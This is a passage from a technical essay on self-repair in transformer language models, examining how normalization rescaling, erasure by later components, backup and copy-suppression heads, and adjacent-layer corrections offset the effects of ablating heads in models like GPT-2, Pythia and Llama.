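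To make this measurable, Goertzel imagines a dial that shows how far the system is from holding the goal securely, with zero meaning fully secure. The system possesses the goal only if its ordinary operation turns the dial back towards zero and damage turns it up only in proportion to the amount of damage. An experimenter could copy a system, delete the goal's statement or the memories that support it, and plot recovery time against damage. Goertzel defines a goal's regenerative depth as the amount of damage from which it can recover. He presents the mathematics as finished but says the experiments are still to be done.

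This standard is stricter than negative feedback. A thermostat corrects the room's temperature, but it can't restore its own setting if someone erases it. It therefore has a goal by Rosenblueth and colleagues' definition but doesn't possess one by Goertzel's.

Ordinary ablation of the name movers leaves a similar gap, because it removes some of the heads that carry out the task but not the earlier heads that steer them away from the repeated name. To apply Goertzel's test, researchers would have to delete the information about which name to favour and see whether later components reconstruct it. Even this would stretch his idea, because self-repair takes place within a single forward pass and he has in mind agents with long-term memories that repair themselves over time.

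A commenter on Goertzel's essay points out a weakness in the proposal. The dial shows that a system has moved away from its goal, but not whether the cause was damage or a justified change of mind, so a system with a deeply possessed goal might undo a good revision. Compensation in a language model raises the same problem. A name mover's contribution can be small because an experimenter has removed it, or because the text gives no reason to copy a name. If a later head restored the name in both cases, it would often make the model worse.

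### What each claim predicts about a backup head

If a backup head has only a causal role, its direct effect on the right name should rise when researchers ablate the name movers. The ablation should also hurt the model's performance more if they hold the head at its clean output, as Gupta and colleagues found for a group of heads in Pythia-12B. A causal role alone implies nothing about why the head responds or what it would do after a different ablation.

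If compensation is the backup head's selected function, then at some stage of training the head's ability to compensate must have improved the model's predictions, and this benefit must help explain the head's current weights. There should therefore be ordinary texts on which the name movers contribute too little and the backup head makes up for it. Models that often lose components during training should also develop stronger backups than otherwise identical models that never do. If instead training shaped the head entirely for other work, and it restores the name only when an experimenter interferes, then its response to ablation is a side effect, like the spare tyre's part in the collision.

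If compensation serves a goal, it should depend on the outcome. Russell observed that a beetle on its back stops struggling when someone gives it something to cling to, because the goal no longer requires any effort. Similarly, a backup head should not compensate if researchers ablate the name movers but restore the lost support for "Mary" in another way. If they also remove the most active backup head, the remaining ones should do more. If the first responses overshoot, later components should correct the excess.

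Anyone who claims that compensation has a goal also has to say what the goal is. It might be to produce the right answer or to preserve the intact model's answer. These are the same on prompts the model gets right, so the prompts it gets wrong are the ones that can distinguish them. If the goal is the right answer, later components shouldn't restore a mistake after an ablation removes its source. If the goal is to preserve the original answer, they should restore the mistake as readily as they would a correct answer.

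## By-product of normalization

Some self-repair comes from normalization and doesn't require any later head or neuron to respond. If an ablation makes the final residual stream smaller, normalization divides the stream by a smaller number, so everything left in it has a larger effect on the output.

When Rushing and Nanda ablated a head and held every later component at its clean output, so that only the normalization factor could change, a noticeable part of the lost logit still came back. They had expected heads and MLP layers to do nearly all of the repair. Interpretability researchers often treat normalization as a technicality that they can approximate or ignore.

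### How rescaling restores a logit

LayerNorm, which GPT-2 and Pythia use, also subtracts the stream's mean and applies fixed weights. Researchers can fold those steps into the neighbouring matrices, leaving only division by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's length. RMSNorm, which Llama uses, doesn't subtract the mean but divides in the same way, so the same argument applies to it.

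Let r be the final residual stream in the clean run, and L the row of the unembedding matrix that belongs to the correct token. The dot product r · L measures how strongly the stream points towards that token, and the logit is

logit = (r · L) / S

Now suppose that an ablation changes one head's output by ΔH and that no other component responds. The stream becomes r + ΔH, and its normalization factor becomes S′:

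new logit = (r · L + ΔH · L) / S′

Researchers measure direct effects with the clean factor, so the change in the head's direct effect, ΔDE, is ΔH · L / S. This means that r · L equals S × logit, and ΔH · L equals S × ΔDE. Putting both into the second equation and subtracting the old logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

The first term is what the logit gains because the model scales up everything that was already there. The second is the head's lost contribution, which the model scales up too. If the factor doesn't change, the first term is zero and the logit falls by exactly the head's direct effect. Since self-repair is Δlogit − ΔDE, the formula can also be written as

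self-repair = (S/S′ − 1) × (logit + ΔDE)

So the repair is a percentage of whatever logit remains after the loss.

In an invented example, the correct token has a logit of 10, the ablated head had contributed 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02, so the stream has shrunk by about 2%. The first term is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, and the second is 1.02 × −0.5 = −0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rescaling alone recovers the other 0.19, or 38% of the loss, without any change in the other components' outputs.

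The repair hardly depends on how much the head had contributed to this token's logit. If the head had added only 0.1 and the stream still shrank by 2%, the repair would be about 0.2, and the logit would end up about 0.1 higher than before the ablation. This could explain some of the overcorrection that Rushing and Nanda saw on individual tokens.

The repair also doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. A token with a low predicted probability can have a logit well below the average, say −10. With the same head and the same shrinkage, that logit would fall by 0.71, which is more than the head's direct effect. Rescaling strengthens the model's existing predictions, including wrong ones, and has no mechanism for returning a logit to its old value. In that respect it is further from having a goal than the marble in a bowl, which returns to the same place.

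### Why the stream shrinks

Rescaling raises the correct token's logit only if the ablation makes the stream shorter. Let h be the head's output and q everything else in the final stream. The squared length of the clean stream is

|q + h|² = |q|² + 2(q · h) + |h|²

Zero ablation leaves only q, so the stream shrinks if the head's output pointed in roughly the same direction as the rest or at right angles to it. It grows only if the output opposed the rest strongly enough for the middle term to outweigh the last one.

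Rushing and Nanda suggest that a head's output usually agrees with the rest of the stream because the outputs of different components are often correlated. When a head strongly favours the correct token, other components probably favour it too. Resample ablation adds some length back, but the replacement output comes from an unrelated text, so it is unlikely to agree with the rest of the stream as well as the original did. The stream should therefore shrink under resample ablation too, though less reliably.

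Their measurements fit this. They ablated one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M over a million tokens and looked at the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest. S/S′ was above 1 on 90.66% of these tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. They chose this head because it showed the effect well, so ablating other heads may shrink the stream less consistently.

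A ratio only slightly above 1 can matter. Two tokens can easily be 10 logits apart, and a ratio of 1.02 then widens that gap by 0.2. For comparison, Rushing and Nanda say that in many models a head's direct effect is significant when it exceeds 1. Zero ablation can produce larger distortions. For another last-layer head in Pythia-160M, it sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token. But for one last-layer head in GPT-2 small, all three methods changed the factor by similar amounts.

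### How much of a loss it restores

Last-layer heads in Pythia are the simplest case, because only the final normalization comes after them and the formula describes the whole response. When researchers ablate a head in an earlier layer, later components change their outputs too, which also affects the size of the stream. Rushing and Nanda therefore attributed to normalization only the self-repair left unexplained by changes in later heads and MLP layers.

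They used this remainder to estimate that normalization offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect. For each head, they took the 2% of tokens with the largest direct effects and divided the remainder by the direct effect on each token. To limit the influence of extreme values, they set negative percentages to 0 and percentages above 100 to 100 before averaging.

The capping raises the average by discarding cases in which normalization made the loss worse, and lowers it by cutting off cases of overcorrection. Rushing and Nanda point out that the average could also be 30% if normalization restored more than the whole direct effect on 30% of tokens and none of it on the others. They call the figure directional, meaning that it shows the effect exists and isn't trivial, but not how large it is.

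They are also inconsistent about what the percentage measures. They calculate it by dividing by the head's direct effect, but elsewhere they describe it as a share of self-repair. The two can be very different. In the invented example, normalization restores 38% of the direct effect but accounts for 100% of the self-repair.

Gupta and colleagues found a smaller contribution in their comparison of six Pythia models. The direct loss was about 0.8 logits, of which normalization restored 0.12 (15%) in the smallest model and 0.009 (about 1%) in the model with 6.9 billion parameters. The other four fell between these values, with no steady trend. In GPT-2 XL, normalization never restored more than 0.21 logits, and it made the damage slightly worse once the researchers had ablated more than about 140 heads.

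Part of the difference from the 30% probably comes from the choice of score. Gupta and colleagues measured the gap between the logits of two names, while Rushing and Nanda measured the logit of one token. Normalization multiplies both names' logits by the same number, so the gap grows by the same percentage as each logit, but the gap was only about four logits in these models. If the right name has a logit of 10 and the wrong one a logit of 6, a ratio of 1.02 adds about 0.2 to the first but only about 0.08 to the gap. Measuring the gap between two plausible answers will therefore tend to show less repair by normalization than measuring a single logit, even if the stream shrinks by the same amount.

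### Why a later audit found at most 4.5%

In true-or-false experiments by Ahmad and colleagues, some later neurons push against the verdict in the clean run but start to support it when the experimenters reverse the earlier signal. To test whether a change in the final normalization factor could produce this switch by itself, they checked one such neuron in each of three models, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, on 50 pairs of true and false statements per model. They report that normalization explains at most 4.5% of the responses they examined.

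Rescaling is not the whole explanation, because all three neurons' contributions changed sign. On true statements, for example, the Gemma neuron's contribution went from −1.42 to +1.22 under the strongest intervention. Rescaling alone would multiply each contribution by S/S′, which is always positive, so a neuron that opposed the verdict would still oppose it.

The researchers then calculated how much rescaling could have changed the neuron's contribution, by multiplying its clean contribution by S/S′ − 1, and compared this with the observed change. In six of twelve comparisons, rescaling would have moved the contribution in the opposite direction to the observed change. In the other six, it accounted for 0.2% to 4.5% of the change. The 4.5% comes from the strongest intervention, which pushed the earlier signal far beyond the values it takes on real statements. When the researchers reversed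 the signal without exaggerating it, the largest share was 0.6%.

The 30% and the 4.5% are compatible because they are shares of different quantities. Rushing and Nanda compared the effect of rescaling on the whole logit with the contribution of the head they had removed. Ahmad and colleagues compared the effect of rescaling on one later neuron's contribution with the total change in that contribution. If a later neuron contributes −0.1 to the logit of 10 in the invented example, rescaling turns this into −0.102, a change of 0.002, while the whole logit regains 0.19. Normalization can therefore restore a good part of what a head contributed and still explain almost none of the change in a particular neuron's contribution.

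The interventions also differ. Deleting a head's output usually shortens the stream. Ahmad and colleagues instead replaced a signal with its opposite, and at the higher settings they made the opposite signal larger than the original. This can lengthen the stream, and it did so on true statements in Gemma and Qwen. Under the strongest intervention in Qwen, normalization weakened every contribution by about 11%. They accept that deletion tends to shorten the stream, and say their audit doesn't carry over to ablation by that method.

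In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) set the three name movers in GPT-2 small to zero and measured how much more damage ablating each remaining head did once the name movers were gone. They then repeated the experiment with the normalization factors fixed at their clean values. The eight backup heads kept about 80% of this increase in damage, while the average increase for the other heads fell below zero.

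Fixing the normalization factors made the backup heads easier to distinguish from other heads. The probability that a randomly chosen backup head had grown more than a randomly chosen other head rose from 94.1% to 98.3%. Normalization had made heads throughout the model look somewhat more important after the ablation, but it did not explain the difference between backup heads and the rest.

### Models that run without normalization

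Engineers added normalization to transformers to keep training stable, not to compensate for lost heads. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues showed in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) that GPT-2 models can work without it after training. Heimersheim first showed this for GPT-2 small in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024).

Removing every normalization step at once ruins the model. Baroni and colleagues instead worked through the steps one at a time in all four sizes of GPT-2, replacing the varying factor with a fixed average over many tokens and training the model a little further after each replacement. On a filtered version of The Pile, the final loss, which measures prediction error, was only 0.03 to 0.1 higher than that of the best version with normalization.

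In these models S and S′ are the same number, so rescaling can't restore anything. For every attention head in GPT-2 small, Baroni and colleagues subtracted the head's output from the final stream and calculated the change in the correct token's logit twice, once with an updated normalization factor and once with the clean one. The difference between the two results is the part of the change that comes from rescaling. In the original model, its average size was 49% of the average change with the updated factor. It was 58% in a control model that had the same amount of further training but kept normalization, and necessarily zero in the model without normalization.

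The 49% is higher than Rushing and Nanda's 30%, but it counts rescaling that deepened the loss as well as rescaling that offset it. It also covers ordinary tokens on which a head contributes little, so even slight rescaling is large relative to the head's contribution. The figure is therefore better evidence that the normalization factor matters than that it repairs the loss.

Models may also learn during training to use the rescaling. GPT-2 has confidence neurons, which Baroni and colleagues found to be inactive in the models without normalization. This fits an earlier proposal that models regulate their confidence through the normalization factor. But the finding gives no reason to think that neurons that regulate confidence on ordinary text also compensate for a missing head.

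The obvious next experiment is to ablate heads in the models without normalization, let later components respond, and compare the self-repair with that in the control models. Any self-repair that remained without normalization would have to come from later heads and MLP layers. Nobody seems to have published this comparison.

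## Later components that already oppose the signal

A loss can also look repaired because a later component was already cancelling part of the signal. Rushing and Nanda illustrate this with two components. An early one adds x to a logit. A later one reads that output and adds −0.7x to the same logit in response, so together they contribute 0.3x. If researchers set the early output to zero, the later component's −0.7x disappears too, and the logit falls by only 0.3x.

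The early component's direct effect was x, but it and the later component that opposes it together contributed only 0.3x, all of which the ablation removed. The self-repair formula gives −0.3x − (−x) = 0.7x, which counts as recovering 70% of the loss, even though no component has taken over any of the early component's function.

McGrath and colleagues call this cancelling "erasure", and Rushing and Nanda call its loss after an ablation "anti-erasure". By their definition, the later component must respond to the earlier one. If a third component further upstream drove both, the earlier one could push the logit up and the later one could push it down without either affecting the other. Their direct effects in the clean run would look like erasure, but ablating the earlier component would leave the later one unchanged, and there would be no self-repair.

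The same arithmetic allows overcorrection. If the later component responded with −1.3x, the pair would lower the logit by 0.3x, and ablating the early component would raise the logit. This could be what happened in Pythia-1B, where Gupta and colleagues found that the response was 128% of the loss. The ablated heads would then have been slightly harmful on balance in the intact model, despite their positive direct effects.

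### A head that suppresses copied words

The best-understood case is head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers that lower the correct name's logit in sentences about Mary and John. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues tried to explain what this head does on ordinary text.

In copy suppression, earlier components predict a token that has already occurred, and a later head attends to that occurrence and lowers the token's logit. For example, "All's fair in love and" should continue with "war", but earlier components copy "love" from the text, so the residual stream favours "love" by the time it reaches head 10.7. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

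McDougall and colleagues first checked the mechanism in the head's weights. They calculated which tokens the head would suppress if it attended to a single token. For 84.7% of GPT-2's vocabulary, the token itself was among the ten most suppressed. They also calculated where the head would attend if the residual stream predicted a single token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, it would attend most to that same token.

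They then isolated this mechanism by keeping only the head's attention to tokens the model was already predicting, and only the part of its output that lowered those tokens' logits. On a large sample of web text, this preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions. The suppression also reduces the model's prediction error on ordinary text, so the head is useful even when nothing has been ablated.

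This ordinary suppression produces self-repair. In the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers raise the logit of "Mary", and the two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, then attend to "Mary" and lower that logit. If researchers ablate the name movers, the residual stream favours "Mary" less, so the negative heads attend to it less and suppress it less. McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later component's direct effect changed after the ablation, and the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the sum of these changes.

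Most of the rest needs another explanation, and backup heads provide part of it. In the intact model, the name movers' output makes the negative heads attend more to "Mary" and oppose that answer, but it makes the backup heads attend less to "Mary". Since backup heads raise the logit of whichever name they attend to, removing the name movers lets them do this more for "Mary".

The backup heads also seem to respond to different information from the negative heads. McDougall and colleagues split the change that an ablation makes to the stream into the part that directly raises or lowers the logit of "Mary" and everything else. They fed these parts separately into the calculation that determines where later heads attend. Most backup heads responded almost as strongly without the first part, so they aren't simply detecting how strongly the stream favours "Mary". It is unclear what they detect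 instead. The negative heads depend more on the first part, but not entirely.

A copy suppression head can also compensate for the loss of another one. When head 10.7 suppresses a word, the residual stream predicts that word less strongly, which leaves less for head 11.10 to suppress. Ablating 10.7 therefore makes 11.10 push the word's logit down more. McDougall and colleagues attribute up to half of 10.7's indirect effect on prediction error to its influence on 11.10.

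The mechanism also appears when a text repeats a sequence of random tokens. Induction heads predict the next token, and some other heads lower its logit. In the published version of the study, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) compared many heads from several model families on this task and on the Mary and John sentences. Heads that suppressed the answer in one task tended to do so in the other. Someone who had studied only one of the tasks might have concluded that these heads were specialized for it.

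McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression heads in Pythia models and in Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but the heads were weaker in larger models. Gupta and colleagues found less self-repair in larger models. Weaker suppression might explain part of that decline, though nobody seems to have measured both in the same models. McDougall and colleagues also say that larger models don't identify the indirect object the way GPT-2 small does, so the 39% figure may not apply to them.

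### Neurons that cancel less

MLP neurons can cancel a signal too. Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in Pythia-160M that comes just before the last MLP layer. They took the 2% of tokens on which that layer repaired the most and found the neuron that contributed most to the repair on each one. On most of these tokens, that neuron lowered the correct token's logit in the clean run and lowered it less after the ablation.

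The layer as a whole usually raised the correct token's logit in the clean run. A researcher who measured only the whole layer would have seen this contribution grow when the head was ablated, and could easily have concluded that the layer had taken over the head's work. Measurements of individual neurons show that much of the increase came from neurons that lowered the logit less than before.

In Llama-7B, Rushing and Nanda ablated one late head and examined the tokens on which its direct effect was largest. The most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer restored at least 10% of that effect on more than 40% of these tokens. Many other neurons changed slightly, some adding to the repair and others working against it. They suspect that about 40% of the layer's neurons are affected and that their small changes largely cancel out. The top few neurons can therefore restore more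 of the effect than the layer does as a whole.

The responsible neurons also differ from prompt to prompt. In the Pythia-160M experiment, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens. Rushing and Nanda suggest that different neurons may erase different kinds of prediction. This variety is one reason they doubt that self-repair has a single mechanism.

Their experiments measure each neuron under only two conditions, with the head intact and with its output replaced. These two measurements can't always distinguish a neuron that opposes the signal in proportion to its strength from one that stops only when the signal falls below a threshold. To tell them apart, researchers have to weaken the signal gradually.

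### Measuring the response at several doses

Ahmad and colleagues did this in their true-or-false experiments with Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. They used pairs of statements that differ only in the fact they assert. One statement might say that Honus Wagner played baseball, and the other that he played hockey. The score is the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers. They kept only pairs where the model got both statements right, between 478 and 598 per model.

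The core consists of the one or two neurons that matter most for the verdict. The researchers set each core neuron to

activation = midpoint + dose × half the difference between the two statements

Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. The midpoint is 4, and half the difference is 2. When the model reads the true statement, dose +1 leaves the neuron at 6, dose 0 sets it to 4, and dose −1 sets it to 2, its normal value on the false statement. Dose −3 sets it to −2, which neither statement produces.

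To measure what a later unit contributes at a given dose, the researchers hold the core at that dose and replace the unit's activation with its value on the partner statement, where the core is shifted by the same amount in the opposite direction. If the replacement shrinks the gap between the right and wrong answers, the unit was supporting the right answer and its contribution is positive. If the gap grows, the unit was opposing the right answer and its contribution is negative. Unlike a direct effect, this measure includes the unit's effects through later components.

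Ahmad and colleagues found that, between doses −1 and +1, a straight line describes many of these contributions:

contribution = own + γ × dose

The slope γ is how much the contribution changes per unit of dose. "Own" is the contribution at dose 0, where the core has the same activation on both statements and so can't indicate which is true. Any contribution the unit still makes there must depend on information that reached it by another route.

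A unit with a negative slope is a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the core's signal falls. A unit with a positive slope is a relay that passes the signal on, so its contribution shrinks when the signal weakens, which adds to the damage.

A counterweight can switch from opposing the right answer to supporting it while its rule stays the same. Suppose that own is 1 and γ is −2. In the clean run, at dose +1, the unit contributes 1 − 2 = −1, which opposes the right answer. It contributes 1 at dose 0 and 1 + 2 = 3 at dose −1, both of which support the answer. A researcher who saw only the clean run and one of the others might mistake this for a change in the rule that compensates for the lower dose.

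Changing "own" while keeping the slope at −2 produces other familiar patterns. All the values in this table are invented.

| Own | γ | Dose +1 (clean) | Dose 0 | Dose −1 | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | an opponent that changes sides |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | an idle backup that switches on |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | a helper that works harder |

So a counterweight only has to contribute less as the core's signal gets stronger, and it can do that without opposing the right answer in the clean run. One neuron in layer 24 of Mistral closely matches the second row on a smaller scale. Its fitted line gives a contribution of 0.002 in the clean run, 0.095 at dose 0 and 0.188 at dose −1. In an ordinary ablation study, it would probably count as a backup neuron.

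### How well the line fits

Of the 81 later units, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero (52 counterweights and 16 relays). Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the threshold for reliability.

The researchers fitted each line at doses +1, 0 and −1, then tested its predictions against model runs at +0.5 and −0.5. For the median unit, the error was at most 9% of the range of its contribution. R² at the new doses was between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model, where 1 means a perfect prediction and 0 means one no better than the unit's average.

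These two extra doses are important because a good fit at the three original doses (−1, 0 and +1) is only weak evidence about the shape of the response. At dose −1, the core takes the false statement's value while the model reads the true statement, and the reverse happens on the partner. If a later unit gets all its information about the answer from the core, its two activations trade places. Its contribution at dose −1 is then the same size as at dose +1 but with the opposite sign, and at dose 0 it is zero. Those three points lie on a straight line no matter how the unit behaves between them. Most units also receive information by other routes, so in practice this holds only approximately.

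Even the half doses can't rule out every kind of switch. A neuron could be inactive while the core is above its midpoint and become more active the further the core falls below it. At any dose other than 0, this neuron would be active on exactly one of the two statements, and its contribution would still change linearly with the dose. But it would already be active in the intact model whenever the core fell below the midpoint, as it normally does on one statement in each pair, so it wouldn't be a reserve that activates only after damage.

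The strongest evidence for the account comes from doses between −1 and +1, where the core neurons stay between two values they have on ordinary statements. A later unit that responds within this range is responding to a signal it also receives without any intervention, so it doesn't need a way to detect that a component is missing.

The weights also support this. Ahmad and colleagues calculated how closely the direction the core writes to the residual stream matches the direction each later unit reads. Units with a closer match tended to have steeper slopes, with a rank correlation of 0.73 across all four models and 0.55 to 0.82 within single models. The calculation uses no prompts, so part of the response is predictable before any experiment. But it doesn't predict whether a unit will be a counterweight or a relay. It also correlates about as well with the size of the unit's contribution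 in the clean run as with the slope, so it may mostly pick out units that matter for the verdict in general.

The pattern also doesn't depend entirely on how the model is disturbed. In another experiment, the researchers trained a small change to the outputs of many layers at once that pushed the model towards the wrong verdict. They also combined this change with the shift in the core. Of 31 units that were inactive or opposed the verdict in the clean run, 15 came to support it on both true and false statements under all three interventions.

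### Limits of the dose law

Ahmad and colleagues conclude, contrary to Rushing and Nanda, that self-repair has a single explanation. Their evidence is good for the units they measured but covers a much narrower range of text. They studied one judgement at one position in the prompt, whereas Rushing and Nanda used ordinary text and found that the responsible neurons kept changing. Each of those neurons might follow a straight line on the prompts where it is active, but that would not explain why different neurons respond on different prompts.

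The researchers chose the units for their links to words such as "true" and "wrong", so the units are also not a random sample. But they fixed the list before running any doses, so they could not have picked the units that best fitted the results.

The researchers also had to adjust the line by giving each unit one value of "own" for true statements and another for false ones, with the same slope for both. With a single value, the prediction for Mistral at the half doses was worse than using each unit's average.

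Outside the range from −1 to +1, the straight line usually fails. Only ten of the 68 units stayed on their lines beyond dose −1, six of them in Llama. One neuron in layer 27 of Qwen shows how the others deviate. On true statements, its line predicts a contribution of about 1.7 at dose −3 and 6.4 at dose −7, but the response exceeded the prediction at first and then levelled off, with measured values of 2.9 and 4.1.

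This matters because many of the most striking reversals happen beyond dose −1, where at least one core neuron has a value that neither statement produces. The researchers located the dose at which a unit's contribution changed sign for 53 units, and for 32 of them it was beyond −1. The Qwen neuron, for example, still opposed the right answer at dose −1, although its contribution had shrunk from −2.86 to −0.50. By contrast, the contribution of a neuron in layer 38 of Gemma had gone from −1.42 to +0.47 at that dose, where it supplied nearly a third of the remaining gap between the right and wrong answers on true statements.

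In the median case, only 39% of a unit's contribution in the clean run came from the core's signal. The rest, its "own" part, was unrelated to the core. For example, one counterweight neuron in the last layer of Mistral already opposes the right answer in the clean run, contributing about −2, but only a tenth of this is a response to the core. The rest has some other cause and remains when the core's signal is gone.

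In Mistral, shifting both core neurons at once produced a larger response than the sum of the responses to shifting each alone, at doses of both −1 and −3. If a later unit had a separate fixed slope for each neuron, the combined response would equal that sum. Ahmad and colleagues think the difference arises because, when only one neuron is shifted, the other still carries some of the signal. Whatever the reason, we can't use a slope measured for the two neurons together to predict what would happen after damage to one of them.

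Ahmad and colleagues measured ten later heads in GPT-2 small, outside the true-or-false task. Seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The other three include 10.1 and 10.6, the two backup heads that showed no measurable response. The law therefore describes the negative heads well but doesn't cover some of the heads that led to the idea of a backup.

These limits make the general claim premature, but they give no reason to return to the view that later components stay inactive until the model is damaged. In the cases that fit the line, a later component follows the same rule before and after the intervention. Whether such a rule could also serve a purpose, as a thermostat's does, is a separate question.

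### Layers that partly reverse the layer before

Whole layers can also oppose each other without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what different layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, counting each attention layer and the MLP layer that follows it as one layer.

The researchers measured cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In five of the seven model families they examined (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the outputs of adjacent layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, with some pairs as low as −0.4. This opposition was strongest in the first two-thirds of each model and did not appear between layers further apart. It was absent in the other two families,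 GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi.

Patrawala and colleagues tested whether the next layer responds to the earlier one by changing the strength of the earlier layer's output before the next layer read it. A negative similarity doesn't prove this, since both layers might respond to something else. The next layer's opposition grew when they doubled the output and shrank when they weakened it. The relation was nearly linear, as one would expect if the next layer responds in proportion to what it reads. Most ablation studies don't test increases.

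When they removed the earlier layer's output completely, the similarity became positive for some pairs, mostly in the earlier part of the model. The next layer now added something that partly resembled the missing output. Under the dose law, a constant rule could produce this reversal if the next layer makes its own contribution in that direction, which its response to the earlier layer usually outweighs. A layer that only cancelled its predecessor would add nothing in that direction once the predecessor's output was gone. The researchers warn that removing a whole layer puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that a different kind of self-repair may be responsible.

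The next layer also cancels some parts of the earlier layer's output more than others. Patrawala and colleagues approximated the next layer's response to small changes in its input and examined the directions that made up the largest part of the earlier layer's output. The next layer removed almost exactly what the earlier one had added in some of these directions, but added about half as much again in others.

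The researchers propose that one layer produces several possible interpretations of a token and the next layer removes those that don't fit the context. At the token "202" in the number "1,808,202", for example, one layer might produce hundreds, thousands and millions as interpretations, and the next might keep only millions. Consistent with this, corrections were more common on numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends heavily on context, than on words like "sustainability". But the researchers say they haven't tested the proposal directly.

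If layers routinely undo part of what their predecessors add, removing one layer should often do less damage than you would expect from its output alone. Nobody has shown how much of the measured self-repair comes from this. Patrawala and colleagues measured the directions of whole outputs rather than contributions to the right answer's logit, and a layer could reverse a large part of its predecessor's output without changing the part that supports the answer. The corrections are also strongest in early and middle layers, while Rushing and Nanda found self-repair of single heads mostly in later ones. GPT-2 shows no such pattern between adjacent layers, so the pattern can't explain the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found there.

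## Many components ready to do the same job

When researchers ablate the name movers in GPT-2 small, some backup heads attend more to "Mary" and copy the name to the output, rather than just stop opposing the answer. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads in different layers can do the same job, and that a later one does it if the earlier ones haven't.

This is part of Rushing and Nanda's iterative inference hypothesis, which they present as speculative. It holds that the residual stream carries a guess at the next token, which each layer improves a little. A layer never receives the true token, so it can't measure how wrong the guess is. The hypothesis must therefore mean that training shaped each layer to add whatever usually helps when the residual stream looks similar. Rushing and Nanda point out that the right token's logit builds up gradually over many components, and that a model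 can still predict fairly well without its last layer.

### How a leftover cue could produce a backup

In the sentence about Mary and John, earlier components write information into the stream at "to" that acts as a cue for a name. A name mover reads this cue, attends to "Mary" and copies the name. Its output also cancels the cue, or adds a signal that the name has been copied, so a later head that could have moved the name does little. If researchers ablate the name mover, the cue stays in the stream, and the later head responds by moving the name.

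The later head follows the same rule whether or not a component is missing, and it doesn't need to detect the absence. Similarly, someone who washes up whenever the sink is full will also do it when a flatmate is ill, without knowing about the illness.

In GPT-2 small, the earliest capable head doesn't do the whole job. If the two name movers in layer 9 cleared the cue completely, the third, in layer 10, would have nothing to respond to. Rushing and Nanda say that the name movers come in earlier layers than the backup heads, but some backup heads share a layer with a name mover, so layer order can't explain why those backup heads do less. The name movers must clear only part of the cue, and heads must differ in how strongly they respond to what is left.

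### Evidence from the heads themselves

On this account, backup heads must already be able to move names. They sometimes do so on ordinary text with nothing ablated, which makes them useful even if they never replace another head.

Rushing and Nanda also gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers read, in place of their usual input, and the backup heads began to move names. This suggests that both groups respond to something in that earlier stream, and that something between the two groups normally stops the backup heads from acting on it. But as Rushing and Nanda note, the transplant is equivalent to zero-ablating every attention head and MLP layer in between. It therefore doesn't show that the name movers stop the backup heads.

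Rushing and Nanda tested this more directly by recording a head's output, adding it to the stream that the head reads, and running the model again. Some heads, which they call self-repressing, then contributed less to the correct token. For one head in layer 21 of GPT-2 medium, they added the output at one, three and five times its normal strength, and the reduction was proportional to the amount added. They suggest that such heads write a signal that their job is no longer needed.

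Part of the reduction could come from normalization. Adding a large vector makes the residual stream vector longer, so normalization shrinks everything else the head reads, including any cue. Adding an unrelated vector of the same length would show how much of the reduction this explains. Normalization can't be the only influence, because other heads are self-reinforcing and contribute more when they read their own output. Some heads appear to show both the reduction and the increase.

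Gong and colleagues provide better evidence that backup heads do some of the repair. When they set the three name movers to zero, the eight backup heads' direct contribution to the gap between the two names rose from 0.57 to 1.68 logits, and the gap shrank only from 2.57 to 2.29. The backup heads contributed more as more name movers were removed. When the researchers then held the backup heads at their clean outputs, the gap shrank by a further 0.57 logits. This is only about half of the 1.11 logits the backup heads had added, possibly because the negative name movers suppress "Mary" less when the backup heads support it less.

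The response also depends on which heads are missing. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. When these sets were removed, a randomly chosen backup head gained more importance than a randomly chosen other head in only 40% of comparisons, compared with 94% when the name movers were removed. The cue account predicts this, since the name movers were still there to do their job, but so does any account in which a later head responds to one particular signal.

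### Networks as ensembles of short paths

The idea of iterative inference predates research on self-repair. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) traces it to work by Greff and colleagues (2017) and Jastrzębski and colleagues (2018) on residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to a running sum, as in a transformer.

In 2016, Veit and colleagues removed layers from trained image classifiers of this design. According to McGrath and colleagues, Veit's team concluded that the networks behaved like ensembles of shallower networks, that the paths that mattered were mostly short, and that layers often didn't depend on one another.

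A path here is a route from input to output. At each layer, information can go through the layer or around it, so a network with three layers has eight paths and one with 32 layers has more than four billion. Removing a layer closes the half of the paths that go through it and leaves the other half open.

An ensemble like this could tolerate damage without any self-repair, because the other paths might have favoured the same token all along. Veit and colleagues' work therefore helps explain why models keep working after ablation. It does not explain why layer 20 of Chinchilla 7B contributed more after McGrath and colleagues ablated layer 18, since that requires the later layer to respond to the ablation.

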